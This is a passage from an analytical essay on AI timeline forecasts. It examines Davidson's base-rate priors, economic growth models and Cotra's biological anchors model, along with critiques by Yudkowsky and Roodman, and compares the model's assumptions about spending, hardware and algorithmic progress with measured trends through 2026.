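Davidson's academic reviewers suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, hard business problems, and the time between the first idea of a technology and a working version. He did not work out the first-trial probabilities for these. With the last one, the estimate varies widely depending on the technology chosen. Computers took about a century from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, and if that is the typical wait, *p* is about 1/100 and the chance by 2036 is 9%. Flight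 took more than two thousand years from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers, which puts *p* near 1/2000 and the chance below 1%.

Davidson responded to the worry that his method would also predict the philosopher's stone by saying that the inputs would differ. Alchemy is no longer the central aim of a serious scientific field, and most experts think AGI is possible in principle. Human beings also show that general intelligence can exist.

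The choice of 1956 looks arbitrary too, since people have always tried to automate their work. Starting in 5000 BC and weighting every year equally lowers the chance by 2036 to 0.2%. But technology changed very little in a typical ancient year. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counted as 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance was about 3%. Starting in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a brain, gives 4.8%. With *p* at 1/300, then, the start date doesn't matter much.

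A more basic objection is that research isn't a series of independent trials. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that the framework treats the development of AGI like repeated tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. But nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because too much had to come first. Davidson discussed this at length in his reply to the reviewers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. He also built a version in which AGI needs several breakthroughs, keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years at 25%. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one breakthrough to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Requiring more breakthroughs makes early success less likely, so more of the 25% falls in later years.

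I find this reply only half convincing.

Davidson's calculation works because it assumes nothing about how many breakthroughs are still missing. In an appendix, Davidson also calculated the odds for specific numbers of missing breakthroughs. Even with Laplace's generous first-trial probability of one half, the chance by 2036 is 20% if one breakthrough is missing, 4% if two are, and 0.8% if three are, provided that the breakthroughs are independent and researchers have been working on all of them since 1956. An opinion about what current systems lack can therefore outweigh everything else in the model, and Davidson deliberately left such opinions out.

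He acknowledged this omission and wrote that, for some people, the most important evidence is how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is advancing. In 2021 he thought that leaving this evidence out made the near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems plainly couldn't run a company or do scientific research. He therefore offered the calculation that rules out AGI before the end of 2025.

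Five years later, the omission could easily bias the estimate the other way. The person in isolation is told the same "not yet" in 2026 as in 1957 and hears nothing about achievements such as DeepSeek's Putnam result. A forecaster can reasonably leave such results out of a starting estimate, but has to include them before settling on a number.

### What economic history adds

Karnofsky's table also includes two studies of economic growth. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) studied the growth of human society over many millennia and found that growth sped up as the world economy got larger. Under exponential growth, the economy's doubling time would have stayed constant.

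A trend like this can't continue forever. Suppose output doubles in twenty years, then in ten, then in five, and so on. The doublings add up to forty years, after which output would be infinite. Roodman added random shocks to make the model more like real history, and it still predicted an explosion. According to Karnofsky, projecting the past forward this way implies explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

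The usual explanation for the acceleration is a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, those ideas produce more food and goods, and these support more people. Davidson's second report, on whether AI could cause explosive growth, dates the end of this loop to around 1880. In much of the world, people later had fewer children as they got richer, so extra output no longer led to population growth. The report, published on the Open Philanthropy site, notes that growth has been roughly constant since about 1900.

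AI could restart the loop in the way Karnofsky described for PASTA, with extra output funding more AI systems instead of supporting more people. Davidson found that many standard growth models, including some designed to explain the last century's steady growth, predict explosive growth if machines can substitute for labour in this way.

The dates from Roodman's curve, 2043 to 2065, are hardly separate evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. For them to hold, economic growth has to accelerate again after staying steady for more than a century, and AI is the main reason to think it might. Using these dates to forecast AI would therefore assume most of what the forecast is meant to show.

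Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far away transformative AI in Cotra's sense was, and a sceptic could object that the rapid growth it implied was too strange to take seriously. Davidson concluded that economics gives no good reason to rule out such growth this century. This answers the objection but doesn't help decide whether the probability of transformative AI by 2036 should be 10% or 1%, so Karnofsky used the growth studies by Davidson and Roodman only to lower the burden of proof. Economists had reviewed Davidson's report, while Roodman's essay had no outside review of its own.

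American income per person has grown at a strikingly steady rate for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Davidson's report on priors accepts this as a possible reason to lower the probability of AGI. But it is weak evidence against his argument, which predicts that growth will accelerate only once AI can replace most human labour.

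## The biological anchors model: from brain comparisons to dates

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate what it would take to build transformative AI, which neither the surveys nor the base rates do. The project grew out of discussions with two technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. She released it as an unfinished draft and asked readers not to spread its graphs on Facebook or Twitter.

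Cotra estimated how much computation researchers in 2020 would have needed to train a transformative model, given the architectures and algorithms of the day and a few years to design the run. The result is one fixed probability distribution. Everything that changes with time, including better algorithms, goes into the calculation of what people can afford.

### The brain's computation

The starting point came from Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, who consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One method counts synapses, the connections between neurons. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 of them, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP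 per second.

Another method starts with a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers can imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith also used a limit from physics. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain running on about 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. The remaining method is based on how fast information moves within a brain.

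Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%. Ten chips that each sustain 10^14 FLOP per second would reach the lower figure, so by 2020 the hardware to run such software was cheap. Nobody had the software, and Cotra's model estimates the cost of getting it from the cost of training it.

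Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's rate, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time in which a model takes in as much as a person does in one second. The factor of ten allows for human engineering being worse than natural selection. Christiano had compared some human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the technologies tend to use ten to a thousand times as much energy, so Cotra's factor is at the low end of that range.

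### A lifetime, and the whole of evolution

Two of Cotra's anchors estimate the total computation needed for training without assuming a model size. One uses the computation a human brain does on the way to adulthood. At 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra thought this far too low for a machine. GPT-3 had been trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text, and DeepMind's AlphaStar had played 10,000 lifetimes of the video game StarCraft. Babies may also inherit a head start from evolution, such as a rough sense of what faces look like. She multiplied the figure by a thousand, "somewhat arbitrarily", which gave a median of 10^27 FLOP.

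The lifetime anchor originally placed a good deal of probability on amounts of computation that companies had already bought. AlphaStar used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million, and if that were enough for transformative AI, somebody would presumably have built it. Cotra therefore set the probability to zero below 10^23 FLOP, left it unchanged above 10^27 FLOP, and tapered the reduction in between. This removed about 30% of the anchor's probability and raised its median to 10^28 FLOP.

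For evolution, she needed the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons appeared, about 10^16 seconds ago. She took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical animal. With 10^21 of them alive at any moment, each doing 10^4 FLOP per second, the sum is:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander puts the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP and counts five anchors in all. Cotra's draft puts it at 10^41 FLOP and lists six anchors. Ahuja and Schmidt, who reviewed criticisms of the evolution anchor in 2023, also count six.

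The figure of 10^41 leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, which could be large. But evolution used computation inefficiently. Its populations were far bigger than an engineer would need, and luck often decided which animals survived. AlphaStar's training run amounts to less than one second of this evolutionary computation. If machines learned only as efficiently as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a primitive jellyfish. Cotra therefore treated the anchor as close to an upper limit, with about a 10% chance that even 10^41 would not be enough.

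### From a brain-sized network to a FLOP total

The three neural network anchors have the most weight and take more steps to calculate. A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. In 2020, networks typically used 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they ran. Cotra estimated that a transformative model would have to run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second, since people speak about 2.5 words per second and react in about a quarter of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settled on about 30, so a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, a little below the number of synapses in a human brain.

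Bigger networks also need more training data. Cotra's formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

*F* is the FLOP per subjective second and *P* the number of parameters. *K* × *P*^0.8 is the number of useful training signals the model needs, with *K* at about 1,700. *H* is the effective horizon length, the subjective time it takes to get each signal. With the exponent at 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs 6.3 times as many signals. It also does more work per second, so training it takes 63 times as much computation. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* points out that the most careful later measurement for language, on DeepMind's Chinchilla model, gave an exponent of 1.

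Here is the medium-horizon anchor with central values, where *H* is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds:

- (3 × 10^14)^0.8 is about 3.8 × 10^11, and 1,700 times that is 6.5 × 10^14 signals.
- At 32,000 seconds each, the signals take 2 × 10^19 subjective seconds, or more than 600 billion years of experience.
- At 10^16 FLOP per second, the whole run comes to 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

Cotra's own median for this anchor is 3 × 10^34, about a seventh as much, presumably because she combined whole probability distributions instead of single values. The difference is less than one order of magnitude, which is small for this model.

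A model can gain years of experience in much less calendar time, because developers can run many copies at once and run each much faster than a person thinks. They still have to pay for the computation behind each subjective second, and the total cost is proportional to *H*.

### Effective horizon length

The effective horizon length is roughly how long two slightly different versions of a model have to run before anyone can tell which is better. They can be compared after each word if the task is predicting the next word of a text, but it might take years if the task is running a company. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought anything from one second to several years plausible.

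She thought much useful work had short horizons, including customer service, routine programming and repetitive factory jobs. But to take over research, a model would have to pick up unfamiliar skills about as fast as people can, and the usual training method needs vastly more practice than a person does. She doubted that anyone would directly write an algorithm that learned this quickly, so training would have to find a model that was itself good at learning. Evolution selected animals for this ability with feedback about once a generation, so her default was a horizon of months or years.

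People can learn a new video game in a few hours, but in 2020 no model could. Cotra's formula suggests this may be because nobody had spent enough on training one to do so. For a model with 3 billion parameters, between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, and a horizon of one hour, the formula gives a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million. (The draft prints 10^11 parameters in this calculation, but the result matches the 3 billion stated just before it.) The failure was therefore compatible with her forecasting model, though it would also be compatible with the method not working.

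The horizon could turn out shorter for several reasons. A model can imitate experts, or people can reward it immediately for steps that usually lead to good results, much as adults praise a child for doing homework. Developers can also train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together. OpenAI trained a strong player of Dota, a team battle game, with a horizon of about two minutes, even though a game lasts about 20. The player's excellent moment-to-moment fighting made up for its mediocre strategy.

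Real jobs mix skills with different timescales, and Cotra tried a simple way to average them. A fixed fraction of the training goes to skills that play out in one second, the same fraction of the rest goes to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. The choice of fraction is a guess about how well quick skills carry over to slow ones. It changes the compute needed for training by a factor of about 150,000, and in 2020 there was hardly any evidence to base it on. She reported that different intuitions about it explained much of the disagreement about dates among the people she talked to.

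### The genome anchor and the weights

The remaining anchor is a compromise between brains and evolution. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, far fewer than the number of synapses, but that is enough to build a brain that learns. So only about that many parameters may have to be learned over long horizons. Cotra combined 7.5 × 10^8 parameters with a horizon averaging five years and assumed the model would need about as much compute to run as a brain. She was sceptical that researchers could soon design a network so compact. The anchor also implied that a model able to learn video games would have cost only two or three million dollars to train, but by 2020 people had tried to train one without success.

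| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | brain computation to age 32, times 1,000, with very low totals ruled out | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | one signal per 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | one signal per 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
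| Neural network, long horizon | one signal per year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | more than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra set the weights by starting with the anchor that needed the most compute. She was 90% confident that the evolution anchor or one needing less compute would work, and 80% confident in the long-horizon network or one needing less compute, though she could imagine someone giving that only a third. She then used her judgement to divide up the 80%. The medium horizon got the largest share because a default horizon of months seemed likely to shrink by two or three orders of magnitude once researchers used the shortcuts, and less likely to shrink by five or six.

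These weights are opinions, as Cotra acknowledged. Each is her probability that the minimum computation needed in 2020 is distributed as that anchor predicts. Someone who thinks short steps of reasoning are enough can move weight to the short-horizon anchor and see how much earlier the date becomes.

### What money will buy

On the supply side, Cotra assumed steady trends in three quantities. One was the price of computation. She assumed that a well-run project could buy roughly 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, and that this amount would double every two and a half years, levelling off by 2100 at about two million times the 2020 figure.

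She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025, about a thousand times AlphaStar's cost, then to double about every two and a half years. She capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, roughly the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, and assumed that this GDP would grow by 3% a year.

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was the ImageNet study that Davidson also used, in which the computation needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because ImageNet researchers were competing on one well-defined test, and nobody can directly measure progress on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. She also capped the total gain at one to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. In a passage that Alexander quotes, she admitted that she had spent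 less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model.

Her reasons for slowing the trend are sensible, but she gives none for speeding it up. ImageNet was an old test, and the easy gains on it may already have been made, so progress on newer and harder tasks could be faster.

### Where the requirement meets the budget

The next table applies these assumptions, with algorithmic progress halving the compute required every three years and a US GDP of $21 trillion in 2020. The last row gives effective compute relative to 2020.

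| | 2025 | 2036 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion | $21 billion | $510 billion (at the cap) |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | 8 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^20 |
| Training compute | 4 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^32 |
| Gain from better algorithms | 3 times | 40 times | 1,000 times |
| Effective compute | 10^27 | 7 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^35 |

To turn this into a probability, take each anchor in turn and find the chance that its requirement is no higher than the effective compute affordable that year. Multiply by the anchor's weight, and add up the results:

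chance by year *t* = sum of [weight × chance that requirement ≤ effective compute in year *t*]

In 2036, the affordable training compute of 7 × 10^30 FLOP is just under the short-horizon median and well above the lifetime median. It is hundreds of times too small for the genome median and thousands of times too small for the medium-horizon median. Most of Cotra's 18% probability by that year must therefore come from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which have a combined weight of 25%. By 2050, the affordable compute exceeds the medians of four anchors with a combined weight of 65%. The total probability is only about half because the distributions are wide, and much of the medium-horizon distribution is still above the affordable level.

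Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the model's best guess at about a 46% chance of transformative AI by 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives a 10% chance by 2031 and 50% by 2052. The probability curve flattens in the second half of the century because spending can grow only as fast as the economy, and gains from hardware and algorithms approach their limits. Cotra also assumed that transformative AI won't arrive this century if the compute requirement exceeds the evolution anchor.

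Between 2025 and 2050, effective compute in the table grows by about eight orders of magnitude. Cheaper hardware contributes three, while spending and algorithms contribute a little over two and a half each. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model amounted to an assumption that Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computation, would continue. This is partly right, since cheaper hardware accounts for about a third of the growth. If hardware prices stayed at their 2025 level, the 2050 budget would fall to 2 × 10^32, still enough for the short-horizon median but well below the genome and medium-horizon medians.

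Algorithms matter just as much, and the model was sensitive to an assumption about them that Cotra made with little research. If she had kept the 16-month halving time, the model would have reached 2 × 10^35 by about 2041 under her best guesses for spending and hardware, unless algorithmic gains hit their limit first. That would have moved the median year about nine years earlier, using only data she had in 2020.

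The model gives the requirement a probability distribution but projects the budget as a single line. In comments that Alexander quotes, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said the model was overconfident because it treated hardware and algorithmic trends as fixed values. Cotra did run conservative and aggressive versions and let readers try their own settings. But her best-guess curve does not allow for the trends being wrong, so its probability of a very early date is too low even if her central values were exactly right.

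### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, thought the entire approach was a mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he imagines arguing with a series of forecasters, beginning in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had used the brain's computing power to project strong AI by about 2010.

Yudkowsky's central argument is that brains and AI programs use computation differently, so the amount one needs can't be used to estimate the amount the other needs. Similarly, the brain consumes about 20 watts, but this doesn't imply that AGI will need 20 watts, or that it should have arrived as soon as engineers could supply a computer with that much power.

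This is a good argument against Moravec, who used the hardware needed to run a brain to estimate when AI would arrive. It is weaker against Cotra, who asked how much computation training would take and had evidence linking that to performance. Networks had been getting predictably better with more computation, while no such trend linked watts to performance. She also didn't claim that any one biological quantity was right. Her distribution runs from the computation used to train AlphaStar to more than the computation performed over all of evolution.

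The width is also a weakness. The measured curves show that more computation helps, but they don't show where on the curve transformative AI is. The method estimates that point only by comparison with a brain, and Yudkowsky is right that nothing guarantees a match. An AI system might do research with a thousandth of a brain's computation, just as a calculator does arithmetic with far less. The brain comparison is therefore a rough guess, used for lack of anything better.

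His other argument is that even if 2020 methods would produce AGI in the 2050s, as the model calculates, that date is too late as a best guess. Researchers will not wait thirty years for computation to get cheap enough. They will look for better ideas, and somebody will probably find one before then. The estimate would therefore be a soft upper bound.

Karnofsky replied that most of the critique was directed at assumptions the report explicitly doesn't make about how transformative AI will be developed. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he had already acknowledged most of the weaknesses people had pointed out to him, but he valued the method for limiting the range of reasonable dates.

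That defense works better for the report than for the forecast. If the model gives a late bound, transformative AI is more than 50% likely by the model's median year. A forecaster who accepts this should put the probability by 2060 above the model's figure, but Karnofsky did not. Transformative AI could also arrive later than the bound if suitable data or training tasks are missing.

Cotra's draft contains a partial answer. She allowed for steady improvement in algorithms and for breakthroughs that make an impossible training problem feasible. She also expected the techniques for shortening horizons to work better by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and wrote that a more accurate version of the model would raise the probability of short horizons over time. This supports Yudkowsky on the direction of the error. She included new methods but probably gave them too little weight.

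Yudkowsky argued that someone would find a better way but gave no rate, so a reader can't tell how many years to subtract from a forecast. The argument applies to a forecast for 2035 as well as to one for 2055, though it gets weaker as the date gets closer, since there is less time for a new method to appear. Separately, his own model of AI led him to think Cotra's dates were too late. If faster growth in computation moves the biological anchors model's median to the early 2030s, then the method he rejected has itself produced most of the correction he asked for. In Alexander's judgement, no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared as of 2026.

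### Whether to average the anchors

David Roodman, whose growth model Karnofsky also used, reviewed an early draft of Cotra's report in April 2020 and objected to how she combined the anchors. They are all supposed to measure the computation needed for transformative AI, yet they contradict one another. The standard way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their probability curves together and rescale the result. Cotra instead took a weighted average, which Roodman thought discarded the information that the anchors must all be consistent with a single value.

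Suppose there were only two anchors, centred on 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, with equal weight and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude each. Averaging the two distributions gives a curve with two humps and about a 25% chance that the requirement is below 10^31. Multiplying them gives a single, narrower hump around 3 × 10^34, more than three orders of magnitude from either anchor's centre, and the chance of a requirement below 10^31 drops to 5%.

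Multiplying probability distributions makes sense when they come from independent measurements of the same thing, such as readings from two thermometers in one room. It is wrong for rival explanations such as Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors, because it favours estimates between the two. Either quick feedback is enough to train a transformative model or it isn't, and a compromise describes neither case. The anchors also aren't independent, since five of the six start from the same kind of guess about how machines compare with brains, and four use the same scaling formula.

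Roodman's suggestion of a single model with two levels of learning is harder to dismiss. Within a lifetime, an animal learns from experience, much as a network does in one training run. Across generations, evolution changes the design of the learner, much as researchers do when they try one architecture after another. The lifetime and evolution anchors then describe parts of the same process, and the question is how much of evolution's search is left for researchers to repeat. Cotra's model counts the computation used in the final training run but not in the experiments leading up to it.

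The choice of averaging makes little difference to the median. Alexander reports that dropping every anchor except the medium-horizon network barely changes the model's estimates, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. The choice matters much more for 2036, because most of the probability Cotra assigned to that year comes from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which would count for little in a curve that forced all six anchors to agree.

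## Spending, hardware and algorithms compared with the model's assumptions

Cotra's model assumes a growth rate for each factor that makes larger training runs affordable. Six years later, most of these rates can be compared with measurements.

The table gives yearly multipliers, so 1.3 means growth of 30% a year. Cotra has two columns because she assumed spending would grow very fast until 2025 and much more slowly afterwards. The measured rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, except the rate for algorithms, which is an Epoch AI figure that Scott Alexander used in Astral Codex Ten.

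| Input | Cotra, 2020–2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Measured | Verdict on Cotra's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | about 4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | about right to 2025, then slow |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | slightly slow |
| Length of training runs | included in spending | included in spending | no separate rate | nothing to compare |
| Training compute | 5.3 | 1.7 | 5 | about right to 2025, then slow |
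| Algorithmic progress | 1.2–1.4 | 1.2–1.4 | 3 | much too slow |
| Effective compute | 6.4–7.4 | 2.1–2.5 | 15 | much too slow |

For the years up to 2025, Cotra was badly wrong only about algorithmic progress. Her assumptions for later years look far too low for both spending and algorithms. Spending has been growing 2.7 times as fast as she assumed it would after 2025, and algorithms have been improving 2.1 to 2.5 times as fast. The spending comparison is provisional because the measured rate is based mostly on earlier years.

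### Spending and chips

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains that Cotra derived her spending path by working backwards from 2040. The leading technology companies had $50–100 billion in cash, were worth about ten times that, and could perhaps borrow half of their market value. A company that expected to build transformative AI might therefore spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the project by 2040. The final training run would account for between a tenth and a half of this, and she settled on $100 billion. Reaching that from $1 billion in 2025 requires spending to double about every two years, but the model uses a doubling time of two and a half years.

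Training costs have in fact been doubling every six or seven months. Individual training runs don't yet show whether this has slowed since 2025, but the companies' total spending suggests it hasn't. A data insight in Epoch AI's *Publications* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. These totals also cover experiments and serving customers. Still, Cotra's spending path assumes that the largest run in 2026 costs only about $1.3 billion, which Anthropic could cover with about a thirtieth of its annual spending at that rate.

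Training compute in 2025 was close to what Cotra had assumed, partly because she had overestimated spending and underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy, and these errors cancelled. Her 2020 assumptions gave a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, the largest known run when xAI released the model in July 2025. By 2022, Cotra had raised her figure for FLOP per dollar more than ninefold, because newer chips were two to three times as powerful, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had used, and developers were getting more out of each chip. Grok 4's run would have cost about $1.25 billion at her 2020 price and about $130 million at her revised price. The true cost was probably somewhere in between.

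Later forecasters did worse, despite having more data. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in earlier contests) expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run had already cost more than that by 2023. The superforecasters' predictions implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years and that the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years. Some argued that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median year of about 2090 for transformative AI.

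Cotra's most accurate long-run assumption was about hardware. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, while Cotra assumed a doubling every two and a half years. At those rates, the difference would take about 19 years to grow to a factor of ten. The measured rate depends heavily on one jump. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

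Cotra's spending figure already accounts for the length of training runs, which Alexander lists as an input she ignored. She priced computation at an hourly rental rate, so a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much. Length needs its own factor only if spending means the cost of buying the chips, which a developer can then use for one month or six. Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute to longer runs, more chips and better chips.

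### How Cotra set the rate for algorithms

Cotra started from the 16-month halving time in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown published in 2020. They retrained six image recognition networks released between 2012 and 2019 and stopped each one when it matched AlexNet, the best network of 2012.

Cotra had two other pieces of evidence. One came from linear programming, a standard way of solving planning problems. On fixed hardware, the time commercial software needed for a set of test problems had halved every 13 months for two decades. The other was Katja Grace's 2013 study of progress in six areas of computing, most of them outside machine learning. Cotra didn't examine that study in detail and relied on Paul Christiano, who thought it was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

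She then slowed the rate and varied it by anchor. The compute requirement halves every two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, every three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and every three and a half years for the human lifetime anchor. She chose slower rates for anchors with lower requirements because she reasoned that there was less compute left to save. She said readers could reasonably adjust the rate in either direction.

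Threefold progress a year means a halving every seven or eight months, which is faster than anything in her evidence. Her fastest source, taken at face value, would have given only 1.9-fold progress a year. Her decision to slow the trend therefore made the error worse, but she would have underestimated progress even without it.

Alexander attributes the difference to the choice of an easy task, which left little room for further efficiency gains. This is plausible but incomplete. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* cites an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition that had put the halving time at nine months by December 2022. Much of the difference must therefore come from how people measured progress, even within the same field.

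### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which compared hundreds of language models from different years and estimated how much less computation the newer ones needed to predict text equally well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the resulting efficiency gain at more than four orders of magnitude over ten years, and the growth in computation itself at seven orders of magnitude.

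Ho and other colleagues took a different approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many tests on a single scale of capability. The calculation is roughly:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here *k* is how much a model gains from additional computation, and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δb in a year, that year's algorithmic progress is e^(Δb/k), the factor by which a developer using the previous year's methods would have to increase computation to match the performance of the new methods.

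With values based on Meta's LLaMA models, *k* is 0.18 and Δb is 0.30, so the factor is e^1.67, or about 5. With values based on LLaMA 2, *k* is 0.20 and Δb is 0.26, so the factor is about 4. The factor is very sensitive to *k*. If *k* were 0.12 and Δb still 0.30, it would be 12. The confidence intervals are therefore wide, from 2 to 10 for LLaMA and from 1 to 10 for LLaMA 2. The paper's central estimate is 6, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

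The highest figures come from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which in December 2025 estimated a factor of 16 to 60 a year. They measure how much less computation a later developer needs to match what the best models could already do. Unlike the first developer, later ones know that the target is reachable and can train on text written by better models. In an extreme case, called distillation, a small model learns directly from a large one's answers. Its training then appears to need very little computation, because the computation used for the large model isn't counted. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out distilled models for this reason.

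Catch-up rates are too high for Cotra's purposes, because she wanted to know when somebody could first afford to train a transformative model, and the first developer has no better model to learn from. The threefold rate is probably too low. It is based on how well models predict text, so it misses most of what developers have since gained by training models to reason before they answer. A rate between 3 and 6 seems reasonable, though the data hardly rule out 2 or 10. All of these are well above Cotra's 1.2 to 1.4.

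### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that this is often false. Improvements that help equally at every scale make up only a minor share of the total gain, and the rest save a larger proportion of computation in larger training runs.

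Suppose the old method needs *C* FLOP for some result and the new one needs *C*^0.9. For a run that would have taken 10^20 FLOP, the new method uses 100 times less compute. At 10^25 FLOP it uses 316 times less, even though the method hasn't changed. As long as training runs keep growing, someone who measures efficiency against the old method will see algorithmic progress every year, while someone who measures against the new one will see none. This is why the paper concludes that the measured rate of progress depends strongly on the choice of reference algorithm.

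*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges the same problem and suggests that progress might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. Its data were too sparse to test this, so it assumes the same rate at all scales. Nobody knows the rate at 10^34 FLOP, where Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor lies.

Scale dependence also weakens the formula for effective compute, which multiplies computation by algorithmic gains as if the two were independent. If part of the threefold rate comes from larger training runs, algorithmic progress will slow whenever growth in computation does. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models a different link, in which developers find better algorithms by using computation for research, so slower growth in computation eventually slows capability growth too. On either account, a forecast that keeps algorithms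 improving threefold a year after spending has levelled off is too optimistic.

### Two published comparisons

Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold. He took his numbers from John Crox, who in 2025 updated Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress with newer data. Crox himself, however, gave 2.5-fold a year for expected growth and about 12-fold for actual growth.

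The two measured figures, Alexander's 10.7 and Crox's 12, both include a factor of three for algorithms and differ only in the growth of physical computation. Alexander used growth of 3.6 times, which he got by multiplying separate estimates for spending, prices and the length of training runs. Crox used a direct count of the computation developers had put into their models. In June 2024, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put growth in this computation at four to five times a year, and Crox's 12 uses the lower figure. Epoch AI's latest estimate is five times a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, which would make the total 15.

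The expected figures are harder to match. Crox's 2.5 describes the default settings of Davidson's model, in which physical computation grows about 1.9-fold a year and algorithms improve about 1.2-fold, with a little extra from better hardware. Cotra's model has no single rate. With a three-year halving time for algorithms, her assumptions imply average yearly growth in effective compute of:

- 6.6 from 2020 to 2025
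- 3.8 from 2020 to 2030
- 2.6 from 2020 to 2050
- 2.2 from 2025 to 2036

Alexander's 3.6 is therefore a fair summary of what she expected for the 2020s, and 2.5 of what she expected for the whole period up to her median year. Alexander may also have written 3.6 by mistake, because his essay gives the same number for the measured growth in physical computation. Either way, measured growth per year was about three to six times faster than expected.

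### What the rates do to the date

Alexander describes AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude away, which would take effective compute from 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to 10^35. The next table shows how long that would take at a constant growth rate. It is only an illustration, since no forecaster expects constant growth for decades and Cotra explicitly assumed otherwise.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years for twelve orders of magnitude | Year reached from 2020 |
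|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |
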